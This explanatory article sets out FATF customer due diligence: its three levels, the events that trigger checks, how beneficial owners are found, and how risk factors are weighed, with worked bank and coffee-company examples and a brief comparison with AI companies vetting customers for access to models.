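# Simplified, standard and enhanced customer due diligence under FATF standards, and triggers for AI access

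## What customer due diligence is and who sets the standard

Customer due diligence (CDD) is the set of checks that a bank or other regulated firm makes on its customers: who the customer is, who owns it, what it wants the service for, and whether its later activity fits what the firm knows about it. Firms make these checks at three levels (simplified, standard and enhanced), depending on the risk that the customer will use the service to launder money or finance terrorism. Most national rules follow a standard set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body.

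### Why states make banks check their customers

Money laundering means handling the proceeds of crime so that they look lawful. A drug trafficker will struggle to buy an office block with a suitcase of cash, so he launders the money until it appears to belong to a company with invoices and several years of bank statements. Terrorist financing, by contrast, may use lawful money such as wages or donations, and is a crime because of what the giver intends the money to pay for.

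The amounts differ too. FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), a history for the body's thirtieth anniversary, gives a United Nations estimate of USD 300 billion for the world's drug trafficking proceeds in 1987, and puts the cost of planning the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about USD 500,000. A bank that looked only for large sums would miss terrorist financing of that size. The same history quotes Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund, who said in 1998 that 2 to 5 percent of global GDP "would probably be a consensus range" for laundering. His figure reflects expert opinion at the time, not a measurement.

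States enlist banks because banks see transactions that the police do not. According to the FATF history, traffickers in the 1980s used banks much as any other business did, and their profits disappeared into the financial system once the money crossed a border. A bank that knows its customer can refuse the business, and if it accepts, its files give investigators a name to start from. It can also recognise a payment that makes no sense for that customer. When it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, it sends a confidential suspicious transaction report (called a suspicious activity report in the United States and the United Kingdom) to the national financial intelligence unit. This agency analyses the reports and passes on what the police can use. The American unit is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

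Due diligence must also identify the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf it acts. Otherwise, anyone could defeat the checks by registering a company. Suppose a company opens an account, a second company owns the first, and a lawyer holds the second company's shares on behalf of one man who gives all the instructions. The first company is the customer, and the man is its beneficial owner.

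The examples here are mostly banks, but the duty also applies to other financial institutions and to certain non-financial businesses and professions, including casinos, estate agents and lawyers. In 2018 and 2019, the FATF amended its standards to cover businesses that exchange or hold virtual assets such as Bitcoin.

### The FATF and its hold over countries

The leaders of the G7 created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 and asked it to study money laundering techniques, review existing government measures and propose further ones. It began with 16 members: the seven summit countries, the European Commission, and eight more countries with relevant experience, such as Switzerland and Australia. Its first report, FATF (1990), contained 40 Recommendations. The *White paper on crime 2012* (Ministry of Justice, Japan, 2012) lists among the original aims requiring financial institutions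 to identify customers and report suspicious transactions, criminalizing the laundering of drug money, and confiscating the proceeds.

At that time, the standard targeted only drug money. The FATF later widened it to the proceeds of other serious crimes, added terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 added the financing of weapons of mass destruction, which it calls proliferation financing. The present Recommendations date from 16 February 2012, when the FATF merged its 40 Recommendations with nine Special Recommendations on terrorist financing. It has amended them many times since, most recently in June 2026. The FATF was formally temporary for its first thirty years, until ministers gave it an open-ended mandate in April 2019.

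*Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020*, a scholarly note on the FATF's constitution, traces its founding to one very short paragraph in the economic declaration of the 1989 summit. The FATF has no treaty basis, and its Recommendations are not legally binding. A bank's due diligence duties therefore come from its own country's law, which the legislature has written, more or less closely, to match the Recommendations. Over 200 countries and jurisdictions have committed to the standard, most of them through nine regional bodies modelled on the FATF, and they keep that commitment partly because they inspect one another.

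These inspections are called mutual evaluations. A team of assessors examines whether a country's laws match the Recommendations, which the FATF calls technical compliance, and whether the system works in practice, which it calls effectiveness. The team visits the country, as one visited the United States in March 2026, and drafts a report with ratings. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, the assessors then present the draft to the Plenary, the meeting of all members, which is held three times a year. Overruling a finding takes a consensus of the members, and the country under assessment has no vote. The report then goes through a quality review and is usually published about two months after the Plenary approves it. The country must then fix the faults, and in the current round of evaluations it receives a roadmap with deadlines.

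The FATF may put a country that does badly enough on one of two public lists. The "grey list" names jurisdictions under increased monitoring, which have agreed to correct serious weaknesses by set dates. The "black list" names high-risk jurisdictions against which the FATF calls on all other countries to act. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), citing a FinCEN notice, reports that on 30 October 2026 Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco came off the grey list, while Iran, North Korea and Burma stayed on the black list. *International cooperation*, a summary by the Finnish financial supervisor FIN-FSA, adds that the FATF expressed significant concern about Vietnam's slow progress and will consider next steps if the country shows no tangible improvement by the next Plenary.

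The lists have force because of how banks in other countries respond to them. FinCEN's notice told American institutions to consider the FATF's stance towards the listed countries when reviewing their policies and procedures. A company in a listed country may then face slower payments and longer questionnaires from foreign banks, regardless of its own conduct. This gives its government a reason to hurry that doesn't come from a treaty.

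### Recommendation, Interpretive Note and guidance

FATF documents do not all carry the same weight, and arguments about what "the FATF requires" often depend on which kind of document someone is citing. The standard itself, as FATF (2012) defines it, consists of the Recommendations, their Interpretive Notes and the definitions in the Glossary. A Recommendation states the obligation, usually in a page or less. Recommendation 10, for instance, sets out customer due diligence. Its Interpretive Note is much longer and explains how to apply it, covering companies and trusts, higher and lower risk, and possible enhanced or simplified measures.

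Assessors rate countries against both the Recommendations and their Interpretive Notes. The word "should" appears in nearly every Recommendation, and under the Glossary it means "must" when assessors judge compliance. However, the examples in some of the notes are only illustrations, and a country need not copy them into law.

The guidance and best-practice papers, on subjects such as digital identity and politically exposed persons (people who hold or have held prominent public functions), are not part of the standard. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, describes them as non-binding supplements (FSB, 2012). The Recommendations are not legally binding either, but a country can receive a poor rating for ignoring an Interpretive Note, but not merely for departing from a guidance paper. Guidance still has influence because national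 supervisors borrow from it when they write their own rules.

### The three levels of checking

Standard due diligence is the starting point and consists of Recommendation 10 as written. The FATF text has no special name for this level, but uses the terms "simplified" and "enhanced" for measures that depart from it.

| Level | When | How much | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified due diligence | The assessed risk is lower and national law allows lighter measures | The same kinds of check in reduced form, such as less frequent updates of the customer's details | A life insurance policy with a very small yearly premium |
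| Standard due diligence | The ordinary case | Identify the customer and any beneficial owner, verify both, understand the purpose of the relationship, and monitor it | An employee who opens a current account to receive wages |
| Enhanced due diligence | The assessed risk is higher, or the rules demand this level | More evidence, for instance on where the money comes from, and closer monitoring | A foreign government minister who opens an account |

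Simplified due diligence still requires the insurer in the first row to know who its policyholder is, but the insurer may put less effort into finding out and review that information less often.

The table reflects two decisions. The first is whether to check a customer at all. This depends on a trigger, which is an event that requires due diligence under the rules, such as the opening of an account. The second is how much to check. This depends on risk factors, which are features of the customer, product, country or delivery channel that raise or lower the level of due diligence. A restaurant that asks to open a business account sets off a trigger, just as a software firm would. The restaurant's heavy use of cash is a risk factor because criminal cash mixes easily with legitimate takings.

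For a few customers, the bank does not get to make the second decision. The foreign minister in the table is a mandatory enhanced case, a customer who must get enhanced due diligence however low the bank considers the risk, even after a twenty-year relationship.

### From uniform rules to the risk-based approach

The 1990 Recommendations had little of this gradation. Institutions were to identify their clients from an official or other reliable document and keep a record. They were also to pay special attention to unusually large or complex transactions, but the basic duty was the same for a pensioner as for an arms broker. Staff can learn such a rule quickly, and a supervisor can test compliance by checking files for copies of identity documents. But the rule spreads effort evenly over customers whose risks differ widely, and it shuts out people who lack those documents.

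The FATF moved away from it in two steps. In its 2003 revision, it let risk adjust only one of institutions' many duties, customer due diligence. Institutions still had to apply the due diligence measures to all customers, but they could decide the extent of those measures according to risk. They were to apply enhanced due diligence to higher-risk categories, and countries could permit reduced measures where risks were low.

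In the standards the FATF adopted in 2012, the risk-based approach became Recommendation 1, the foundation for the rest. Under this approach, the extent of the measures should be proportionate to the assessed risk. A country assesses the money laundering and terrorist financing risks it faces, each firm assesses the risks in its own business and customers, and the firm then puts more effort where it finds more risk. The FATF held two public consultations before adopting the text. The first, between October 2010 and January 2011, drew 75 written submissions, 51 of them from the financial sector. The FATF then reconsidered parts of its proposals on the risk-based approach and customer due diligence, and held a second consultation between June and September 2011, which drew 73 responses.

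The 2012 version, however, required countries to mandate enhanced measures where risk was higher, but only permitted them to allow simplified measures where it was lower. Countries that never allowed simplified measures, and banks that never used them, faced no consequences. Banks also have an incentive to check too much, since a supervisor may fine a bank for checking a launderer too lightly but is unlikely to fine it for asking a low-risk customer for an unnecessary document. In February 2025 the FATF amended Recommendation 1 and several Interpretive Notes, including the one on due diligence, to stress proportionality and "require countries to allow and encourage simplified measures" where risks are lower. This change, after thirteen years, suggests that merely permitting simplified measures had not done enough.

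The opposite worry is that a firm that rates its own customers may be tempted to give a profitable one a low risk rating, and a supervisor will find it harder to fault a judgement than a missing passport. This worry best explains the cases where enhanced due diligence is mandatory. They are parts of the older, rule-based method, which the FATF has kept for situations where it does not want to rely on the firm's discretion.

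### Sanctions screening

Sanctions screening is separate from due diligence, though people outside the field often confuse them because banks perform both on the same customers, sometimes in the same software. In screening, a bank compares the names of customers, their beneficial owners and the parties to a payment with official lists of persons and organisations whose assets governments or the United Nations Security Council have ordered banks to freeze. Recommendations 6 and 7 cover the lists that concern terrorism and proliferation. If a match is genuine, the bank must freeze the assets without delay.

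The duty to freeze a listed person's assets applies whatever the customer's level of risk. A pensioner with a small savings account may get simplified due diligence, but the bank must still freeze her account if she is on the sanctions list. Screening gives a yes-or-no result, whereas due diligence involves a judgement of degree. Exceptions, such as the humanitarian exemptions in Security Council Resolution 2761 of 2024, come from sanctions law and never from the bank's opinion that a customer seems safe. In 2020 the FATF required countries and firms to assess how proliferation sanctions might be breached or evaded. Such an assessment can lead a bank to look harder for hidden matches, but the bank must still act on any match it finds.

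The FATF's country lists are not sanctions lists either. Burma is on the black list, and the FATF asks for enhanced due diligence there, but not the further countermeasures it seeks against Iran and North Korea. A Burmese trader who is on no sanctions list may still hold a bank account abroad after answering more questions. Due diligence and sanctions screening are still connected, because a bank can screen only the names it knows, and it learns a beneficial owner's name through due diligence.

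Companies that sell access to AI models can borrow the screening half of this system fairly directly, since a list of people one may not serve works much the same way for any product. The graded half is harder to adapt. A bank asks more questions because of who the customer is, where the money comes from or how the product works. Some AI companies have begun to check customers more closely when they want a stronger model, or fewer refusals in a field such as cybersecurity or biology, but these companies have no counterpart to Recommendation 10 that sets out which facts should trigger closer checks.

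## The events that require due diligence and the four standard measures

Recommendation 10 prohibits banks from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts in obviously fictitious names. Under the current FATF text, banks must carry out due diligence when they start a business relationship, handle certain occasional transactions, suspect money laundering or terrorist financing, or doubt the identification data they already hold.

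### Starting a business relationship

Most due diligence begins when someone opens an account, takes out a life insurance policy or enters some other lasting arrangement with a firm. No minimum amount applies, because a launderer could open an account with a small deposit and move large sums through it later. A student who deposits EUR 20 therefore triggers the same duty as a shipping company that expects to move millions.

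Recommendation 10 does not define a business relationship, and in borderline cases whether a small payment triggers any checks depends on the definition. In the European Union, a 2024 regulation gives the new Authority for Anti-Money Laundering (AMLA) the task of setting the criteria. AMLA's *Consultation Paper Draft RTS under Article 19(9)* (2026) proposed criteria for identifying business relationships, occasional transactions and linked transactions. The Electronic Money Association, a trade body for payment firms, objected in its *EMA response to AMLA consultation on RTS on AMLR Article 19(9)* (2026) that the proposed definition was too broad, since it might turn a small one-off transaction into a business relationship merely because the customer had registered online.

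The objection has merit, even though the association's members would save money under a narrower definition. Nearly every online service asks its users to register, so if registration alone creates a relationship, the threshold for occasional transactions would rarely matter online. But a registered customer can return more easily than a stranger at a counter, and the firm keeps a record that lets it follow the customer's activity over time. The same difficulty arises with registration for an AI service.

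### Occasional transactions and certain payments

An occasional transaction is one that a firm carries out for somebody with whom it has no continuing relationship, such as a traveller changing cash at an exchange bureau. Due diligence is compulsory for these transactions above USD/EUR 15,000. The threshold is USD/EUR 1,000 for firms that exchange or transfer virtual assets and USD/EUR 3,000 for casinos.

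These thresholds would be easy to evade if each transaction were counted separately, so the Interpretive Note treats several operations that appear to be linked as a single transaction. Suppose a man with no account at an exchange bureau changes EUR 7,000 in cash at each of two branches on Monday, then asks to change another EUR 6,000 on Tuesday. Each sum is below EUR 15,000, but together they exceed it, so the bureau must carry out due diligence on him if the exchanges appear to be linked.

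The bureau had no duty to identify him on Monday, so it has to notice the link from other evidence, perhaps a phone number, a camera image or a clerk's memory. If he sends two friends with part of the cash, it may have no evidence of a link. The Note also sets no period within which transactions count as linked. Firms that look back only one day will miss launderers who spread their transactions over a longer period, but looking back a year will flag tourists who return every summer.

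A lower threshold makes it harder to avoid due diligence by splitting a sum into smaller transactions. A customer with EUR 20,000 needs only two visits to keep each exchange below EUR 15,000. At a virtual-asset firm, he would need at least twenty transfers of no more than EUR 1,000 each, and twenty transfers in a week form a pattern that software can detect. However, the lower threshold also subjects many customers with nothing to hide to due diligence.

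Certain payments trigger due diligence under Recommendation 16, often called the travel rule, which governs the information about sender and recipient that must accompany a payment from one institution to the next. Under this rule, an institution may have to check a person without an account who wants to send money abroad, even if the sum is far below EUR 15,000. Lighter identification and verification are enough below USD/EUR 1,000. The FATF revised Recommendation 16 in June 2025, and according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026), it expects all countries to be ready to implement the changes by the end of 2030. Until then, the institutions sending and receiving a payment may be following different versions of the rule.

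The relief for small payments seems to help fewer people than the text suggests. In *Revised FATF guidance on inclusion finalized*, CGAP reports that large banks do not use it for cross-border transactions because the rule's design has led to fragmented regulation. CGAP promotes financial services for poor people and wanted a more generous rule, but its explanation is plausible. A bank that sends money to a hundred countries may find it cheaper to apply the strictest requirement to every payment than to track what each country allows. CGAP also criticises the FATF for exempting card payments but not instant payments, so two customers who buy the same thing may face different rules if only one pays by card.

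### Suspicion, and doubt about old data

Suspicion triggers due diligence regardless of any threshold or exemption. For example, a customer with no account may want to send EUR 300 and give the clerk two different stories about who will receive it. If this leads the clerk to suspect terrorist financing, the institution should normally identify the customer and any beneficial owner, and verify both identities. It should also report the suspicion. This trigger covers the small sums that terrorist financing may involve, which no practical threshold would catch.

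The one exception is when a bank reasonably believes that the checks would alert a customer it suspects. It may then skip the checks and file only the report, because Recommendation 21 forbids a bank to reveal to a customer that it is reporting him, and a sudden request for a passport may reveal that.

The last trigger is doubt about whether the data a bank already holds on a customer are true or adequate. Until it has reason for such doubt, the bank may rely on its earlier checks and need not identify the customer again for each payment. The Interpretive Note gives as examples a suspicion of money laundering about that customer, and a material change in the use of the account that does not fit the customer's business profile. If a hairdresser's account begins to receive large transfers from abroad, for instance, it may now be controlled by someone who bought the login details.

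Customers who joined a bank before the rules existed, or before they became stricter, may not trigger a check for years. The FATF therefore wants banks to apply due diligence to existing customers too, at appropriate times and according to materiality and risk, taking into account when the bank last checked them and how good the data were. A bank with two million old files could therefore start with companies and leave dormant savings accounts until later.

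### Risk decides how far the checks go

A bank cannot skip required due diligence, even for a customer it considers harmless. Under footnote 43 of the Interpretive Note, the risk-based approach applies to the extent of the measures, such as how much evidence the bank seeks and how often it reviews the customer's file, but not to when due diligence is necessary.

A customer from a high-risk trade who changes EUR 300 at a counter does not trigger due diligence merely by belonging to that trade. The bureau needs an actual suspicion, and a risk factor is weaker than that. Most restaurants, for example, handle a lot of cash, but most of them don't launder money.

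This division also helps supervisors. If firms could rate a customer's risk so low that they did no checks, they would have no file that could later show the rating was wrong. The division is not exact, however, because suspicion and doubt both require judgement, and two honest clerks may disagree about the same facts.

Risk also has some influence on the thresholds, but lawmakers and regulators set them, not individual firms. The FATF set the lower figure for virtual assets. The EU regulation requires AMLA to specify high-risk firms, sectors or transactions for which a lower threshold should apply. In strictly limited circumstances, countries may exempt an activity where they have shown the risk to be low, but a bank cannot grant itself such an exemption.

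### Identifying and verifying the customer

Once a trigger has occurred, Recommendation 10 requires the bank to apply each of the four measures. The wording of the measures on purpose and monitoring refers to a business relationship, so for a one-off exchange of EUR 16,000 the bank mainly has to find out who the customer is and whether he is acting for someone else.

Identifying customers means establishing who they claim to be, and verifying their identity means checking that claim against reliable, independent documents, data or information. A woman who types her name and date of birth into a form has identified herself. The bank verifies her identity by comparing those details with a passport or a government database. The standard does not require a passport, so countries can accept digital identity systems or other evidence.

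For a company, the bank needs the name, the legal form and proof that the company exists, such as a certificate of incorporation. It also needs the rules that govern and bind the company, the names of its senior managers, and the address of its registered office and, if different, of its main place of business. If an employee opens the account for the company, the bank must also identify that employee, verify his identity and confirm that the company has authorised him to act.

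### Finding the beneficial owner

The second measure is to identify the beneficial owner and take reasonable measures to verify that person's identity, until the bank is satisfied that it knows who the owner is. For a company, under the Interpretive Note, the bank first looks for natural persons with a controlling ownership interest, then for anyone who controls the company by other means. If it finds nobody in either search, it identifies the senior managing official.

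For example, a holding company owns 60% of a trading company, Clara owns 30% and David owns 10%. Anna and Boris each own half of the holding company. The holding company is not a natural person, so the bank has to look through it to its owners. Anna and Boris each indirectly own half of 60%, or 30%, of the trading company.

| Person | Share of the trading company | Counts at a 25% threshold | Counts at a 5% threshold |
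|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% × 60% = 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | 50% × 60% = 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Clara | 30%, held directly | Yes | Yes |
| David | 10%, held directly | No | Yes |

The Note offers 25% only as an example of a threshold, though many people in the field treat it as the FATF's rule. Mondaq's *Beneficial Ownership in Complex Entities and Legal Arrangements* describes guidance from Nigeria's central bank under which anyone who ultimately holds at least 5% of the shares is a beneficial owner, so a Nigerian bank would have to identify David as well. The lower threshold can mean identifying many more owners, since up to twenty people can each own 5% of a company but no more than three can each own over 25%.

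Any fixed percentage also gives people a reason to arrange their holdings to stay below it. If Anna held 60% of the holding company and Boris 40%, her indirect share of the trading company would be 36% and his 24%, and Boris would drop out of the bank's file without selling any shares in the trading company. The calculation would also understate Anna's control, because as majority owner she could decide how the holding company votes its entire 60% stake in the trading company.

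Banks look for control by other means because the people who hold a company's shares may not be the people who control it. Suppose David once lent the trading company most of its capital, on terms that let him appoint and dismiss its directors. He owns only 10% but runs the business, so he is a beneficial owner whatever the ownership threshold. Clara may likewise hold her 30% on behalf of a brother, in which case a bank that records her as the beneficial owner has identified the wrong person.

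It should be clearer how hard a bank must look for someone like David. Under the Interpretive Note, the bank goes on to the second step if it doubts that the shareholders it found are the real beneficial owners, or if nobody controls the company through ownership. A bank that has found Anna, Boris and Clara, and has no particular doubts, could read this as permission to stop. FATF's March 2023 *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* describes the necessary information more broadly, including both people with a controlling ownership interest and people who exercise ultimate control in other ways. The broader reading is safer, because David's loan agreement gives him the same power whether or not the bank has doubts. But the guidance is not binding, and a bank that stops early can cite the wording of the Note.

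The last step is a fallback for when the bank finds no beneficial owner. If a hundred cousins each own 1% of a family firm and none of them directs it, the bank identifies the senior managing official, usually the managing director, and takes reasonable measures to verify that person's identity. Under the guidance, this does not make the managing director a beneficial owner. The bank should record the person as the senior managing official. Otherwise, an investigator who opens the file years later could think the bank had found a beneficial owner when it had not.

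Verifying all this is harder than drawing the diagram. The obvious source is the company registry, but the FATF guidance warns that some registries store what companies send them without checking it, and that in many countries the information is not reliably up to date. A registry extract may therefore contain only the customer's own unverified statements. The guidance adds that criminal networks deliberately spread company formation, ownership of assets, professional advisers and bank accounts across several countries so that no single authority sees the whole arrangement. If the holding company in the example were registered abroad, the bank might have to ask Anna and Boris for its shareholder register and then look for a way to verify it. How much checking is reasonable depends on the risk.

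Trusts and some listed companies are exceptions to this pattern. A bank need not identify a listed company's shareholders if the stock exchange's disclosure rules ensure adequate transparency about beneficial ownership. A trust has no shares, so the bank identifies people by their role: the settlor who put the assets in, the trustees, any protector who supervises the trustees, the beneficiaries, and anyone else with ultimate control.

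### Purpose and monitoring

The bank must also understand the purpose and intended nature of the relationship, and obtain information about it "as appropriate". For a wage earner's current account, most of this is clear from the type of account. For the trading company, the bank will want to know what it trades, with which countries, and roughly how much money it expects to move each month. If the company says it imports coffee for about EUR 200,000 a month, the bank can compare later payments with that description.

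That comparison is part of the fourth measure, ongoing due diligence. Throughout the relationship, the bank examines transactions to see whether they fit what it knows of the customer, the business and the risk, including where necessary the source of funds. It must also keep its information current, particularly for higher-risk customers. A vague answer about purpose is most harmful at this stage. If the company had written only "general trading", a payment of EUR 900,000 for used cars would not contradict anything in the file.

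### When verification may come later

A bank should normally verify the customer and the beneficial owner before or while it establishes the relationship or carries out the occasional transaction. Countries may let it finish verification afterwards, but only if it does so as soon as reasonably practicable, manages the risk effectively in the meantime, and needs the delay to avoid interrupting normal business. This permission covers only verification, so the bank must still ask who the customer is at the start.

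The Interpretive Note lists remote business and securities trading as examples of cases where identity can be verified after the business relationship begins. A securities broker may have to carry out an order at once because the price is moving. In life insurance, the insurer records a beneficiary's name when the policyholder chooses one and verifies the beneficiary's identity at payout, which may be thirty years later.

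Until verification is complete, the bank must restrict what the customer can do. The Note suggests limiting the number, type or amount of transactions, and monitoring large or complex ones that are unusual for that type of relationship. An app-based bank might let a new customer receive up to EUR 500 but block withdrawals and foreign transfers until it has checked her identity document. These limits matter because money that has left the account is hard to recover, and if verification fails, the bank will have to end the relationship and consider filing a suspicious transaction report.

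The Note used to list remote business both as a reason to allow later verification and as an example of potentially higher risk. FATF (2025) narrowed the second use, so that remote business now counts as an example of higher risk only where the firm has not taken appropriate steps to reduce that risk. The FATF's reasons were that remote business has become standard practice in many countries and that digital identity systems may lower the risk. The same technology also weakens the case for delaying verification, because a bank will struggle to argue that it had to let a customer trade first when an app can verify a passport in a few minutes.

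## The risk factors that raise or lower the level of checks

The Interpretive Note to Recommendation 10 gives about two dozen examples of features that may raise or lower risk, including remote business. Once a trigger has occurred, the bank weighs such features to choose between simplified, standard and enhanced due diligence. It first chooses when it takes the customer on, and may change the level later as it learns more.

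### The FATF's examples

Paragraph 15 of the Note lists situations where the risk may be higher. Paragraphs 16 and 17 cover situations where it may be lower, provided the country or the firm has adequately analysed that risk.

| | Potentially higher risk | Potentially lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Unusual circumstances, such as a large unexplained distance between customer and bank; non-residents; companies or trusts that hold personal assets; companies with nominee shareholders or bearer shares; cash-intensive businesses; ownership that looks unusual or too complex for the business | Financial institutions and other regulated firms that comply with rules of FATF standard under effective supervision; listed companies whose disclosure duties make their beneficial owners adequately transparent; public administrations and enterprises |
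| Country | Countries with inadequate controls against laundering and terrorist financing, significant corruption or other crime, or links to terrorism, according to credible sources; countries under sanctions or embargoes | Countries with effective controls, or with little corruption or other crime, according to credible sources |
| Product or delivery channel | Private banking; anonymous transactions, which may include cash; remote business without appropriate measures to reduce the risk; payments from unknown or unconnected third parties | Life insurance with a premium below USD/EUR 1,000 a year, or below USD/EUR 2,500 if paid once; pension insurance without early surrender or use as collateral; workplace pensions funded from wages, if members cannot assign their interest; limited products meant to widen access to finance |

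Several of the higher-risk features make it harder to see who owns something. A nominee shareholder appears in the company's register but holds the shares for somebody else. Bearer shares belong to whoever has the paper certificate, so they can change hands without leaving any record. Cash is also hard to trace, because a banknote doesn't show who owned it before. Lower-risk products are less useful to a launderer because they accept little money or make it hard to withdraw, as with a pension that can't be accessed before retirement.

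The FATF's examples of lower-risk customers include no private individuals. A pensioner with a small savings account can still qualify for simplified due diligence because of the product or the country, or because the country or the bank has justified it with its own reasons.

The country row is imprecise because a customer may be a citizen of one country, live in a second and trade with a third, and the Note does not rank these connections. It also allows for differences between regions of the same country, so a bank could treat a border district with heavy smuggling differently from the capital.

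The Note offers these examples as guidance. They are not mandatory or complete, and may not be relevant in every case. FATF says it gives countries this flexibility because their legal and financial systems differ too much for identical measures. For instance, in a country where most shops take only cash, a bank that treated every cash-intensive business as higher risk would have to apply enhanced due diligence to most of them.

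Outside the cases where enhanced measures are mandatory, the bank can choose how to assess risk, but it must apply those measures if it concludes that the risk is higher. If it places a company with bearer shares in the standard category, it needs a written reason, because a supervisor who finds the company there will want to know why.

FATF's *Risk-Based Approach for the Banking Sector* (2014) is still available, but it carries a notice that it does not reflect later changes to the standard, including the 2025 revision of Recommendation 1. FATF advises reading it alongside its newer guidance on risk assessment and financial inclusion.

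### Variables that can push either way

A cash-intensive business appears only on the higher-risk side of the table. Paragraph 19 adds a few variables that can raise or lower the risk, depending on the facts of the case: the purpose of the account or relationship, the size of the deposits or transactions, and the regularity or duration of the relationship.

Risk depends partly on the purpose of the account. A bank can predict nearly every payment from an account that a company uses only to pay its thirty employees, but if the same company wants to hold money for its clients, the bank is exposed to people it has never met. Risk also depends on whether the amount of money fits the customer's business. A turnover of EUR 200,000 a month is normal for an importer but very unusual for a hairdresser. Small sums do little to reduce the concern when the risk is terrorist financing.

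Regular payments usually lower the risk because they make exceptions easy to notice. A long relationship usually lowers it too, since the bank has years of payments to compare with the latest one. But criminals can buy an old company because its age looks reassuring, in which case the bank's payment history reflects the previous owners' business.

The variables may also change how much a risk factor matters. A retired Norwegian couple who open a Spanish account to pay the electricity bill on their holiday flat are non-residents, one of the higher-risk examples. But the purpose is plain, the sums are small and the payments come every month, so standard due diligence is easy to defend. It would be much harder to defend for a non-resident who wants to receive EUR 2 million from a sale he describes only as "an investment".

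### Weighing the factors and mixing the levels

The FATF expects a firm to consider all the relevant risk factors before deciding the overall level of risk. The Note provides no formula for weighing them, so two higher-risk factors do not automatically outweigh one lower-risk factor.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, takes the same view. According to PayTechLaw's *Revised EBA guidelines on money laundering and terrorist financing risk factors*, the EBA's position is that firms should look at the situation as a whole, and that an isolated factor does not necessarily move a customer into a higher or lower category. The EBA has written separate lists of risk factors for particular sectors, including currency exchange offices and crowdfunding platforms, but even these are not exhaustive. It also accepts that some services carry limited inherent risk, such as account information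 services, which include apps that show a user's balances at several banks in one place. These apps never hold the user's money, so a launderer has little use for them.

A customer also does not have to get the same level of due diligence for every measure. The Interpretive Note to Recommendation 1 gives the example of a bank that applies standard due diligence when it accepts a customer and enhanced due diligence for later monitoring, or the reverse. Paragraph 18 of the Interpretive Note to Recommendation 10 similarly warns that a customer who is lower risk for identification and verification is not automatically lower risk for monitoring.

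The reverse combination might suit a family company with a complicated ownership structure whose only income is rent from one office building. The bank would investigate the ownership thoroughly at the start. Because the same tenants pay the same sums every quarter, standard monitoring would probably catch anything unusual after that.

Firms were previously allowed to vary their measures in this way but did not have to consider doing so. FATF explains that, since the February 2025 amendments, they must at least consider differentiating their measures according to the type and level of risk. The change matters because a single label for the whole customer is simpler to administer, and a bank that uses one will tend to apply the strictest level to every measure, putting extra effort into checking passports even when the risk lies in the payments.

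### One company, four changes

The trading company from the previous section imports coffee for about EUR 200,000 a month. Anna and Boris own 60% of it through their holding company, Clara owns 30% and David 10%. If all four live in the bank's country, the holding company is registered there, and the trading company's customers pay by bank transfer, standard due diligence is defensible. The ownership has two layers, but Anna and Boris can explain the holding company in a sentence and the bank can verify it.

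It is a slight concern that the coffee comes from a country with a reputation for corruption, but much of the world's coffee does, so this hardly distinguishes the company from its honest competitors. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks that writes standards on financial crime, advises that a high country risk rating should not necessarily rule out business in that country. The bank should instead ask whether its controls are strong enough to manage the risk. If the invoices and shipping documents match the payments, the bank can reasonably stay at the standard level of checks.

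Each of the following changes starts again from this company.

First, Clara turns out to be a nominee who holds her 30% for her brother. Enhanced due diligence is now the safer choice, because her name in the register hid a beneficial owner and the bank does not know what else the family has left out. Standard due diligence could still be defensible if Clara disclosed the arrangement herself, the bank has verified her brother's identity, and the arrangement has an ordinary explanation, such as an inheritance that the family has not finished dividing. Simplified due diligence would be very hard to justify, because the bank would be putting less effort into collecting the very information that is in doubt.

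Suppose the company also sells coffee by the cup from four market stalls and deposits EUR 60,000 in cash a month. The bank knows the owners as well as it did before, so it has little reason to investigate them further. The new risk is that drug money could be deposited as coffee revenue. Standard checks at onboarding and enhanced monitoring afterwards would therefore fit well.

The bank can first check whether the forecast is plausible. At EUR 3 a cup, EUR 60,000 means 20,000 cups a month, or roughly 170 a day at each of the four stalls if they open every day. A busy stall could sell that many. If the company forecast EUR 180,000 from the same stalls, each would have to sell 500 cups a day, which is more than one a minute for eight hours. The bank should then get an explanation before it opens the account, and enhanced due diligence throughout would be the better choice.

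A stock-exchange listing can lower the risk. If the owners sell shares to the public on an exchange that enforces strict disclosure, much of the information about ownership becomes public. Simplified due diligence on identity and ownership is then defensible, provided that national law allows it and the bank has no contrary evidence. A listing on an exchange with weak disclosure rules would not justify this. Even with strict disclosure, the bank learns little from the listing about whether a particular payment is really for coffee, so standard monitoring remains sensible.

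Finally, suppose the company asks an insurer only for a life policy on its chief buyer, at a premium of EUR 600 a year. The premium is well below the EUR 1,000 that the FATF gives as an example, and the policy pays out only if the buyer dies. Simplified due diligence is defensible, because almost nobody could launder a useful amount this way. The policy's low risk doesn't justify lighter checks by the company's bank on the current account, through which EUR 200,000 still passes every month.

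The level of checks is harder to decide when risk factors conflict. If the company with the undisclosed nominee wants only the EUR 600 policy, the customer is higher risk but the product is lower risk. Standard due diligence seems the most reasonable choice, but a cautious insurer could choose enhanced, and the Note would support either decision if the insurer had recorded sensible reasons. A suspicion of laundering would rule out simplified measures however small the premium.

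### Crude proxies and honest customers

A bank cannot observe whether a new customer intends to launder money, so it uses facts it can observe as proxies, such as whether he lives abroad or runs a car wash. Critics object that these proxies are crude and that most of the people flagged this way have done nothing wrong.

The objection holds even when a proxy is informative. Suppose a bank has 90,000 resident customers, of whom 1 in 1,000 launders money, and 10,000 non-residents, of whom 5 in 1,000 do. Non-residents are five times as risky, but they account for only 50 of the bank's 140 launderers. Giving enhanced due diligence to every non-resident would subject 9,950 honest people to extra questions and leave the other 90 launderers in the standard category. The result will be similar wherever laundering is rare and the higher-risk group is small.

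The checks also burden some customers more than others. A wealthy non-resident can pay a lawyer to assemble the documents, while a seasonal farm worker may give up. Professional launderers can learn which features draw closer checks and recruit a resident with an ordinary job to open the account.

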